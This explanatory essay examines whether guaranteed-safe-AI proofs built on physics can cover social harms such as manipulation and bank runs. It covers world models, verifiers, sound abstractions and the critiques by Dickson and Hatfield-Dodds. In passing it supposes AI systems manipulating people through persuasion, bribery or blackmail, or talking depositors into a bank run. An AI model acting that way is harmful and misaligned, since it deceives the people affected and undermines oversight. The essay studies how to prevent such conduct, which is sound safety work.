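# Whether harms to people and institutions can be specified in physical terms

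## How a safety proof depends on a model of the world

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety, comparable to the assurances regulators demand for aircraft and nuclear plants. Each proposal combines a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, and a procedure for proving that the system produces only those outcomes. Some supporters want to base the description of the surroundings on physics, because physical laws have been tested more than any other account of the world. Critics object that many of the harms people fear from AI are social and depend on human behavior and shared meaning, so a proof about them would need psychological and social models, which nobody has verified.

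Manipulation is influencing what people believe or choose by getting around their judgment. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the AI systems they have built. Economic disruption is damage to the markets, jobs and institutions that people rely on for their income and savings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the family, covers such harms. It begins with human extinction and permanent disempowerment, but it also lists disinformation and the centralization of economic or political power, and it presents its approach as a solution to the AI safety problem in general. Supporters therefore cannot answer the objection by saying that the approach was never meant to address social harms.

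### What a formal proof establishes

Testing checks a system only on the cases someone runs, while a formal proof covers every case. For example, suppose a program receives two whole numbers, a and b, and returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. A tester could try a million pairs without ruling out a failure on some other pair. A proof that the program always returns the larger number needs only two cases, which together cover every pair. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, and b is no larger. If a < b, the program returns b, which is larger. A simple piece of software called a proof checker can confirm each step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that found the proof.

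Test results also become outdated when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That record no longer reflects real driving conditions if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

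A proof does not age in that way, but it does depend on assumptions. The two-step proof above assumes that the machine carries out comparisons as the programming language defines them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Such an attack can succeed even when every line of the proof is correct, because the actual chip may not behave as the proof assumes.

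Proofs can still be useful. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system with a formal proof of correctness. It withstood sustained attempts to break it on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In that case, the model of the machine was accurate enough for the proof to hold in practice.

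### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues gave names to the parts of such a guarantee. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the vocabulary of the world model. A verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or that puts a bound on the probability of a violation. For a system A, a world model M and a specification S, a verifier of the strong kind establishes that

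P(A violates S, given M) ≤ p.

When p is 0, this is an outright proof of safety within the model. The inequality doesn't refer to the actual world, so to apply the result there, someone also needs good reason to believe that M allows for everything relevant the world can do and that S captures the harm people care about. The verifier doesn't establish either of these. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should therefore represent all future effects of the system that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing for too many possibilities.

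Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple rule for how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. If a proof covers n time steps and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the real system meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong on any given day and the proof covers a year, the guaranteed probability is only about 69 percent, since 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69. This figure is only as reliable as the value of ε, which somebody has to be able to defend.

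Some properties of an AI system can be proved without a model of the world. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original thesis of the ARIA programme, gives the example of adversarial robustness, which roughly means that small hostile changes to an input do not produce bad changes in the output. This property concerns only the relation between inputs and outputs. Physical safety concerns outcomes, so proving it requires a world model. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice requires one too, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from the system, which is difficult with black-box models.

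### Six levels of world model

World models differ in how much support they have. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would deliver if it succeeded, regardless of how likely it is to succeed.

| Level | What serves as the world model |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit. Assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the design of the system. |
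| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities attached. People can test whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature. |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities attached, perhaps built with the help of machine learning, which human experts have audited in full. |
| 4 | Models of real-world phenomena, with formal proofs that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. |
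| 5 | Nothing. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

Level 5, the highest, suits properties whose truth does not depend on the surroundings, such as whether a program returns the larger of two numbers. For harms in the world, the highest level available is level 4, and the dispute over physics is about that level. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that leaves out nothing the underlying physics could do, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Confidence at level 3 rests on the judgment of the experts who audited the model, while at level 4 it would rest on the laws of physics, a chain of proof, and measurements of the situation to which those laws apply.

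A single system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues expect engineers to use strong models for engineered parts such as sensors and weaker ones for the social domain, where they say the same rigor will not be available. They suggest modeling human behavior nondeterministically, as a set of possible behaviors with no probabilities attached. *AI and World Models* (2026) says that a world model fit for certifying an AI system must include the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. But if a proof about a social harm uses a level 4 model of the computers and a level 2 model of the people, the result depends on both, so confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the model of the people.

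### Two senses of "in physical terms"

Specifying a harm in physical terms can mean defining it or predicting it. A physical definition is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of a physical state or a history of such states. To predict the harm physically, one applies the laws of physics to the present state and derives whether that condition will come true.

An event can be easy to define in physical terms but hard to predict, or the reverse. "More than 50 millimeters of rain fall on the city on 1 June next year" is easy to define physically, but nobody can predict today whether it will happen. Physics can be used to model the path of a pen signing a contract and the drying of the ink quite well, but whether the signature amounts to consent depends on what the signer understood and on local law.

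A level 4 guarantee needs both a definition of the harm and a way to predict it. The specification has to use the vocabulary of the world model, so the harm must be defined in terms that the physics supports. The verifier then has to derive that the harm stays improbable or never happens. If the definition is inadequate, the proof may be sound but concern the wrong thing, and even a well-defined harm allows no proof without prediction or some substitute for it. Prediction also takes more than knowledge of physical law. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a given molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that have to come from observation. The same presumably holds for whether a given sentence will frighten a given person.

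### A bank and its depositors

Suppose an AI system sends messages to a bank's 1,000 depositors, and the bank fails if more than 300 of them withdraw their money on the same day. The safety specification can then be very short. It requires W ≤ 300 on every day the guarantee covers, where W is the number of depositors who withdraw that day.

The world model has to connect the messages to W. Part of this connection is ordinary engineering, such as how a message gets from a server to a phone and how a withdrawal later changes the bank's ledger. The rest depends on the depositors, who may read or ignore the message, believe or doubt it, ring a relative, or notice a queue outside the branch before deciding whether to withdraw their money. The part of the world model that describes their behaviour is its human layer. The verifier must show that, according to the whole model, W stays at or below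 300 for every message the AI system might send, or that it does so with some stated probability.

A property of the messages alone would be much easier to verify. For example, a proof that a filter blocks every message containing the word "insolvent" would need no human layer. But it would establish nothing about W, because a message can frighten a depositor without using that word.

The example makes the physical approach easier in one respect, by giving the harm a sharp numerical threshold. But the threshold covers only the bank's failure. It does not settle whether the AI system manipulated the depositors or whether the bank's staff could have stopped the messages once withdrawals began.

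### Formal assurance in 2025 and 2026

No one can yet give a guarantee of this kind for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The resulting report, *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), described formal verification as offering a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions" but stated that existing techniques could not support strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. It listed sound abstractions of physical laws as a research direction and called them "challenging to construct". The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), published in July 2026, repeated the assessment of frontier systems almost word for word.

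Consensus documents change slowly, so the repetition might mean little by itself, but technical work from the same months supports the same conclusion. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents rigorous bounds on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model writes an answer piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The possible answers therefore form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the exact probability of that answer. The algorithm searches for harmful branches and adds up their probabilities. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so it is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer.

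A safety guarantee needs an upper bound on the probability of harm, and Nazeri and colleagues describe an older sampling method that gives one. If none of 1,000 sampled answers to a prompt is harmful, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt alone is at most about 0.53 percent, at 99 percent confidence. In both methods, an answer counts as harmful if a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator flags it. This property concerns only the text of the answer, and the calculation does not represent a reader.

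Work on AI agents, systems that take actions as well as produce text, has advanced further in monitoring than in proof. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, reports monitors that check a running agent against formal rules, taking milliseconds per rule. It lists translation into formal rules and scaling among the open problems. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, as "an aspirational north star". It acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

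Proofs about ordinary software have advanced much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that they hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of a particular processor type and the Linux operating system. These guarantees therefore also depend on a world model, but people designed the processor and the operating system and wrote down how they should behave, while no comparable document exists for a bank's depositors.

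The history of the ARIA programme shows where its funders expect progress. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to refute the claim that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, and named power grids and epidemics as test cases. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would drop its plan to fund specialized AI systems, because general models were acquiring the needed skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA still hopes to extend the programme to epidemiology and macroeconomics, where human behavior matters a great deal. Ammann writes that for scientific models of that kind, the target of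 verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency".

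## The case for building safety proofs on physics

Supporters of a physical foundation point out that computer processors and bank depositors are both made of matter, and that physicists already know the laws matter obeys under ordinary conditions. They would build the world model from those laws.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, gave this position its most ambitious form. No system can do what is provably impossible, however intelligent it becomes, so they propose that people keep control of the specification and the program that checks proofs. An untrusted AI system can then design a program or a machine and supply a proof that the design meets the specification. Finding the proof may take an enormous search, but checking it is easy. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a 300-line checker for the proof language Metamath. They conceded that AI systems could not yet search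 well enough, but expected this to change soon. For ordinary software it largely has, as Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries show.

Proponents insist on proof because they expect an intelligent adversary, who could fake reassuring evidence but could not get a false theorem past a proof checker. They also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may well find.

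This inference holds only relative to the axioms. Suppose the only axioms about the bank are that it has 1,000 depositors and that each may or may not withdraw. Then W ≤ 300 can't be proved, because the axioms allow all 1,000 to withdraw. Real depositors might still never do so, since the axioms may leave out something true about them. Physics is appealing partly because its laws make strong axioms. They rule out a great deal, and experiments have tested them very accurately.

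### Known physics and everyday conditions

The physicist Sean Carroll makes the most careful argument that these laws are complete enough for the purpose. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), he argues that physicists fully know the laws underlying everyday life, at one level of description. The everyday world supervenes on a theory's physical facts if nothing in everyday life could differ unless those facts differed too. The theory he means combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's account of gravity, in conditions where gravity is weak. The physicist Frank Wilczek named it the Core Theory, and wrote in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) that experimenters had tested its equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

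Carroll relies on the Core Theory being an effective field theory, which means that it comes with an energy limit and that its predictions below the limit do not depend on the details of what happens above it. If quantum mechanics, relativity and the principle that distant events do not directly affect each other all hold, a theory that works up to a certain energy per particle should work everywhere below it, even in situations nobody has tested. Older theories lacked this feature. Newton's law of gravity did not specify where it would fail, so physicists had to learn from observation that it fails where gravity is strong. For all they knew beforehand, it might have failed at high speeds or for antimatter.

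| Process or limit | Energy per particle (electron volts) |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Fusion of two forms of hydrogen into helium | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Generous upper limit for everyday life | 10⁹ |
| Range that particle accelerators have explored thoroughly | up to 10¹¹ |

Everyday life stays at least a hundred times below the tested limit. Carroll also argues that any unknown particle that noticeably affects ordinary matter, perhaps through the chemistry of brains, should turn up in accelerators. His argument relies on a property of field theories called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron that collides with its antiparticle must be able to produce the unknown particle, at a related rate.

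Physicists used an accelerator at CERN to look for such particles indirectly, by measuring the decay of a heavy particle called the Z boson. The decay rate depends on how many kinds of light, weakly interacting particle the Z can turn into. The measurement gave 2.984 kinds, with an uncertainty of about 0.008, and the three known kinds of neutrino account for that number. This rules out another kind that interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino, and neutrinos hardly interact at all. About 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a human body in a lifetime, and roughly one collides with an atom. Other experiments show that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimeter must be weaker than gravity.

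Carroll calls this a set of good reasons rather than a proof, and he assumes that the world is entirely physical. Another physicist, Page (2020), objected in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Page seems right about the direct evidence, since nobody has checked the equations particle by particle in a living brain. But the indirect evidence is strong. Brains contain the same electrons and nuclei as everything else, at energies well inside the tested range, so a special law for brains would have to leave no trace in any other experiment.

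A safety proof could use the Core Theory only under the conditions where it holds. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the specification to include a clause that the AI system never moves beyond those conditions. A system that created a small black hole would violate this clause. Some cosmic rays also exceed the tested energies, including one detected in 1991 that carried 3.2 × 10²⁰ electron volts. But such particles are rare, and an adversary would find them extremely hard to produce.

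### From physical law to a working device

Nobody could verify a power grid by calculating the path of every electron in it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a physics-based model to require immense computation. They propose to reduce it as scientists do, by modeling a fluid without tracking its molecules, molecules without tracking their atoms, and atoms without tracking their elementary particles. Tegmark and Omohundro call on researchers to formalize this hierarchy of approximations, bound the error each one introduces, and translate the errors into limits on how a real lock, motor or DNA synthesizer can behave.

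For a memory chip, the chain might run as follows.

1. **Fundamental law.** Under ordinary conditions the Core Theory reduces to electrons and nuclei that interact through electromagnetism and gravity.
2. **Materials.** From this, a proof derives ranges for bulk properties, such as how much charge leaks through a given insulator at a given temperature.
3. **Components.** Using only those ranges, another proof shows that a memory cell, which stores a 1 or a 0 as charge, keeps its value until the chip next refreshes it.
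4. **Devices.** From the behavior of the cells and their wiring, a final proof shows that the memory always returns what a program last wrote to it.

A programmer could then rely on the description of the device and forget the physics. For this to be safe, each layer must cover the one below, which means that it allows everything the lower layer can do. Dalrymple and colleagues define this requirement, sound abstraction, in a footnote. Let X be the set of states of the detailed system, and let f be the rule that gives its next state. Let A be a set of abstract states with its own rule g, and let a be the relation that links each detailed state to the abstract states describing it. Both rules may be probabilistic. The abstraction is sound if

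f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. The left side means running the detailed system for one step and then describing the result. The right side means describing the starting state and then running the abstract model for one step. The abstraction is sound when the abstract model always allows for what the detailed system actually does.

A water tank makes a small example. It holds between 0 and 9 liters, in whole liters. Each minute it gains one liter if it holds 5 or fewer, and loses two if it holds 6 or more. Call the tank low at 0 to 3 liters, medium at 4 to 6, and high at 7 to 9. The abstract model then needs just three rules:

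- A low tank stays low or becomes medium.
- A medium tank stays medium.
- A high tank stays high or becomes medium.

A soundness check can start with a tank that holds 3 liters, which counts as low. After a minute it holds 4, which counts as medium. The abstract model allows a low tank to stay low or become medium, so it covers this step, and the other nine starting levels pass the same check. A tank that starts low never becomes high, because no rule leads to "high". Simplifying the first rule to "a low tank stays low" would make the model unsound, because it would miss the step from 3 liters to 4.

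Soundness limits what can be proved, however. The abstract model allows a low tank to stay low forever, although the real tank reaches medium within four minutes. A proof based on the model can therefore show that the tank never overfills, but not that it ever fills. In general, a coarser model makes proofs easier but leaves fewer things provable.

Sound abstractions can also be stacked. If the component layer covers the materials layer, and the device layer covers the component layer, then the device layer covers the materials layer too. A proof about a whole device could therefore, in principle, rest on fundamental physics. Physical approximations are rarely exact, so each layer must allow for error. If an insulator's leakage is calculated as 5 units, with a possible error of 1 either way, the next layer must allow for any value from 4 to 6.

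### Bounding behavior without simulation

One might object that even a perfect physical model would be useless, because nobody could simulate every future it allows. But a proof doesn't always need a simulation. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from its resting position. Physicists call this a harmonic oscillator, and its law of motion is

m d²x/dt² = −kx.

Its energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is its speed in the direction of x. Differentiating gives

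dE/dt = v(m d²x/dt² + kx) = 0,

because the law of motion makes the bracket zero. The energy therefore never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² can never exceed E, so

|x| ≤ √(2E/k)

at every moment in the future.

Suppose the mass is 1 kilogram, the stiffness is 100 newtons per meter, and someone pulls the mass out by 10 centimeters and lets go. The energy is 0.5 joules, so the mass never moves more than 10 centimeters from its resting position. A bound can also be found when the starting state isn't known exactly. If the mass might also have been moving at up to 0.2 meters per second at the start, the energy is at most 0.52 joules and the bound rises to about 10.2 centimeters. Friction only removes energy, so the bound still holds. An outside push can add energy and break the bound, so the specification would have to exclude or limit such pushes.

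The example shows that a verifier can sometimes bound an infinite future with a few lines of algebra, but not that such shortcuts exist for complicated systems. Conservation of energy applies to brains and crowds too, but knowing how much energy they have doesn't help predict how many depositors will withdraw their savings. Supporters accept that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail. They would rather set limits on such a system and prove that it stays within them. For instance, even if nobody can predict how long a program will search for an answer, engineers can stop the search after a minute, switch to a safe fallback, and prove that the fallback always takes over in time.

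### Why proofs should reach the hardware

Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips, illustrates what supporters fear from models too abstract to include the hardware's physical behavior. A chip packs its memory cells into dense rows. If a program repeatedly accesses the same cells, the electrical disturbance can flip nearby bits, including bits the program has no permission to change. Attackers can use this to extract cryptographic keys. A model in which each cell keeps its value until a program writes to it is not a sound abstraction of such a chip, because the chip can take a step that the model excludes.

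The problem has grown worse as manufacturers have packed cells more tightly, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around the defenses. Supporters would like manufacturers to build chips whose behavior provably matches their digital description. For the many flawed chips already in use, they propose a formal model of the electrical effect. An AI system could use this model to identify the dangerous access patterns and rewrite programs so that they provably never produce those patterns. Tegmark and Omohundro also cite a malicious chip design with a hidden capacitor. A rarely used instruction gradually charges the capacitor, which opens a back door once it is full. The chip's digital description would not show this charge.

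These cases strongly support extending proofs below the digital layer when an adversary is involved, but they do not show that a proof must go down to fundamental physics. A model of charge leakage based on careful measurements of real chips might be enough to exclude Rowhammer, even if nobody had derived the model from the Core Theory.

### Deriving the freezing of water

Skeptics dispute that scientists ever derive higher layers from lower ones in the way a level 4 model requires. They argue that someone who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how to predict the details, such as the form of ice called ice VII that appears under high pressure. In their view, scientists use experiments at the higher level to help choose different simplifying assumptions for optical fibers, friction, fluids and semiconductors. Models fitted to such experiments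 often have smaller errors than models built from the bottom up. Engineers then add large safety margins to suppress effects they cannot model.

Defenders of the layered picture answer by working upward from the Core Theory. The weak nuclear force matters only for certain radioactive decays, and gravity between molecules is far too small to affect freezing. The strong nuclear force holds nuclei together. Calculating an oxygen nucleus directly from quarks was far beyond the supercomputers of 2024, but physicists have good approximate theories of nuclei. Quantum electrodynamics describes what remains, which is how nuclei, electrons and light interact. Two very different measurements of this theory's central constant agree to about one part in 100 million. The defenders conclude that a calculation from the Core Theory with unlimited computing power would give the right freezing point.

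A long-standing error in semiconductor research suggests that researchers there were not adjusting their approximations until the answer matched the experiment, as skeptics might suspect. For decades, the standard method of calculation underestimated the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. The error persisted even though everyone in the field knew about it.

Both sides can be right because they are arguing about different things. The defenders argue convincingly that water obeys the Core Theory. The skeptics argue that nobody has a chain of derivations from that theory to ice, and a verifier needs one. A verifier can't use a calculation that would require unlimited computing power. The defender of the freezing-point claim conceded that the skeptics were probably right about formal verification.

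Supporters of physics-based proofs also accept that some steps rest on assumptions. To derive the behavior of a gas from that of its molecules, physicists usually assume "molecular chaos", roughly that the velocities of two molecules are unrelated before they collide. A proof can adopt this as an axiom, much as cryptographers assume without proof that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But an adversary with fine enough control over matter might be able to make the axiom false.

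A mixture of theory and measurement can still be very reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theoretical understanding later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. Supporters of safety proofs want to encode engineers' design rules so that a proof checker can confirm that a new bridge follows them. But the rules were written for honest engineers. A designer who wanted a bridge to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out, so proofs against an adversary would need better rules as well as better checking.

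### What supporters claim about people

Tegmark and Omohundro write in their introduction that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Under their definition, a "provably compliant system" can consist of hardware, software, social arrangements or any combination of these, which, taken literally, includes a bank and its depositors.

But the methods Tegmark and Omohundro go on to describe don't include a way to build and test a model of a person. They expect AI systems to be able to sway people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They conclude that small groups of people should not have the power to cause a catastrophe, and that secure hardware should check fixed conditions before a dangerous machine acts. For society at large they recommend mechanism design, the part of game theory concerned with rules that give self-interested people a reason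 to cooperate. They hope networks of automatically enforced contracts could eliminate social dilemmas, in which everyone does worse because each person acts selfishly. This framework models people as agents who respond to incentives, but Tegmark and Omohundro present it as a problem for future research and give no error bound for it.

Omohundro has since described the aim more narrowly, as making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. That requires software without security holes, cryptography that resists mathematical attack, hardware that leaks no signals, and social mechanisms that AI systems cannot exploit through manipulation. The immediate goals do not include deciding which DNA sequences are harmless or finding bad intentions inside a neural network. This program is much more plausible, because software, cryptography and hardware have designers who can state how they should behave.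 Social mechanisms are the exception, because proving that a voting procedure resists manipulation requires some account of how voters respond to what an AI system tells them. The narrower aim therefore still requires modeling people, though less than the broader one did.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue reasonably that safety proofs need not wait for a formal definition of "Don't harm humans", because proofs about things that are easy to specify, such as the rule that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials, would already make the world safer. That is a good reason to start with cybersecurity, but it doesn't settle whether the method can extend to manipulation or economic disruption. Carroll offers no encouragement on that point, remarking that "Understanding atoms and particles doesn't help much with understanding psychology or economics."

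Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar limit in their footnote on toxic molecules. Physical law leaves open the system's initial conditions, meaning its state at the start, and its boundary conditions, meaning what acts on it from outside. They recommend inferring both conservatively, allowing for uncertainty that probabilities can express and uncertainty that they can't. For a molecule, biologists can study cells that are broadly alike from one person to the next, but the initial conditions for a message to a depositor include what that person remembers, whom they trust and what they heard from a neighbor that morning.

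Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general reply to the worry that the world is too complex to model. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans very reliably. They argue that if a system can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has some force, since an AI system that could reliably talk depositors into a bank run would presumably have learned a lot about them. But a verifier has to bound the effect of every message the system might send, while an attacker needs only one message that works and can try again after seeing the response.

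## The case that physics does not reach social harms

Critics of a physical foundation can accept nearly everything Carroll says about atoms and still object that a proof needs more than physics when people are part of how a harm comes about.

1. The harms people fear most from AI, such as manipulation, loss of control and economic disruption, happen largely through what people believe, decide and do.
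2. Behavior and social meaning define these harms.
3. Physics supplies no usable definition of them.
4. Physics supplies no usable prediction of them.
5. A world model for these harms therefore needs a human layer, which describes how people and institutions respond.
6. Nobody has verified such a layer.
7. A guarantee is no stronger than the weakest layer it depends on.
8. So a guarantee against these harms is no stronger than an unverified model of people.

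The claim that meaning defines these harms is philosophical, because no experiment could settle what "manipulation" covers. The claim that physics cannot define them is partly philosophical. It depends on whether a social fact that can take endlessly many physical forms has a physical definition, and on whether anyone could write that definition down. The claims about how harm happens, what physics can predict and what nobody has verified are empirical, so new evidence could overturn them.

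The argument needs only one of its two claims about physics. A level 4 guarantee requires both a definition and a prediction, so if physics fails to supply either one, something else must supply it. The inference that this requires a human layer is easier to dispute, because a proof might avoid describing people's responses by covering every possible response, or by checking something simpler, such as who has access to a machine.

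The point about the weakest layer is arithmetic. Suppose a verifier proves that, in the model of the bank, the chance of more than 300 withdrawals in a day is at most 0.1 percent. The computers and phones depart from their part of the model with probability at most one in a million, and the depositors depart from theirs with probability at most one in five. At worst these chances add up, so the real bank gets through the day with probability at least

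1 − 0.001 − 0.000001 − 0.2 ≈ 0.799.

Even with perfect hardware, the figure would stay at 0.799. If nobody can limit how often the depositors depart from the model, the last term could be as large as 1. The guarantee would then be correct but rule nothing out.

In a 2024 critique of safety proofs, Andrew Dickson gives an example from spaceflight. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs in the Perseverance lander's software would not make it fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor, let alone the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

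### A chatbot reply that may become misinformation

Dickson argues that safety proofs will not provide strong guarantees against threats that are hard to model formally, a category that in his view "includes most or all of the AI threats of greatest concern". He reasons that every serious threat eventually involves an AI system interacting with a complicated environment that includes people. A precise result would require modeling those people, including their minds.

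His example is a world model that can tell whether a chatbot's reply will create misinformation. The modeler does not know whose minds to include in the model, because the person who receives the reply might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger anywhere in the world. The modeler also needs a definition of misinformation. Defining it as falsehood is inadequate, because an accurate statement or an authentic photograph can mislead badly out of context.

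The harm a chatbot's reply will do is hard to predict because its eventual readers are unknown, and hard to define because true statements can mislead. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a bank's customers that the bank closed four branches in March. One customer uses the reply to find a branch that is still open. Another posts it beside a genuine photograph of a long queue outside the bank, which formed because a cash machine had broken. Everything in the post is true, but its readers conclude that the bank is failing.

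The chatbot produced the same text in both cases. A predicate that applies only to the text must classify both cases the same way, so it either blocks a harmless answer or allows a harmful one. A better predicate would have to apply to the whole history, including who read the post and what they took it to mean. The specification, as well as the world model, would then include the readers' understanding.

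Unknown recipients make safety hard to prove even when software interacts only with other software. A programmer who joined the debate over Dickson's critique thought it realistic to prove that a program does what its author wants. Proving that it threatens nothing else is much harder. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet, and ruling this out would require a proof that represents every system the program might reach. That case is still easier than Dickson's, because engineers can copy a database server and reproduce its bugs exactly.

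In a reply to Dickson and other critics, at least one defender of guaranteed safe AI conceded that formally specifying safety for chatbots seems intractable because natural language is so open a domain. The defender recommended the approach for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This restriction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, which includes disinformation in its list of harms.

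### Cells, brains and initial conditions

As a third limitation, Dickson argues that measuring initial conditions is often the hardest and most expensive part of modeling a real system, and he supports this with figures from biology.

In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal cell", which has about 2 billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and Dickson thinks a simulation of how a virus affects it would have to cover years. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about one-millionth of the whole. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. People also had to correct the map's errors by hand.

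By 2025 the Illinois group had extended its simulation to the minimal cell's full life cycle of roughly 100 minutes. That same year, a research consortium published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, along with recordings of how its nerve cells responded while the mouse watched videos. That is about the volume of the human fragment, so a whole human brain is still about a million times larger. Both maps also required cutting the tissue into thin slices, so this method could not provide the starting point for predicting what a living depositor will do.

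These figures matter most if a model has to start from cells, and defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that it doesn't have to. A model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The approximation was good enough for the robot to win matches against people, although nobody certified how large its error could be.

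The disagreement is sharpest over viruses. Dickson wrote that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body. The defender answered that a much smaller calculation could show that a virus cannot infect humans. It would model whether each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus through a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no pair does, the virus cannot enter the cell.

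This would be a sound over-approximation, like the three-rule model of the water tank. It would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it should not miss a virus that can enter a cell. The defender admitted that the full scheme is too hard for current technology. The scheme also leaves a gap that Dickson had mentioned: someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert harmful DNA directly into a cell. Even so, Dickson assumed too quickly that a complete simulation was necessary.

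There is no obvious physical barrier, like the cell membrane, that a frightening message must cross to do harm. A modeler can still leave out the brain and describe depositors at a higher level, perhaps by the share who withdraw after seeing a certain kind of message. Dickson's brain-mapping figures don't count against such a model, but it would be a human layer based on observations of behavior. Supporters who take this route must concede that the guarantee no longer rests on physics alone.

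### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, likes formal verification but thinks its supporters promise too much. His talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification of a system, the implementation that runs, and reality. Each gap between them is a substantial difficulty. He says of the safety problem that "you've just moved it around a bit" if your proof relies on a world model, because someone still has to convince him that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers did threat modeling directly, by listing what worries them and arguing why each item would or would not be a problem.

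Moving a problem is worthwhile if that makes it easier. It often does for ordinary software, because a program's security comes to depend partly on whether a processor follows its manual, and engineers can test that. At the bank, the safety of the messages comes to depend on whether depositors respond as the model describes, which seems about as hard to establish as the original claim. Threat modeling has the same difficulty, because an analyst who concludes that a message is unlikely to start a bank run also relies on assumptions about how depositors behave, and may never have written them down.

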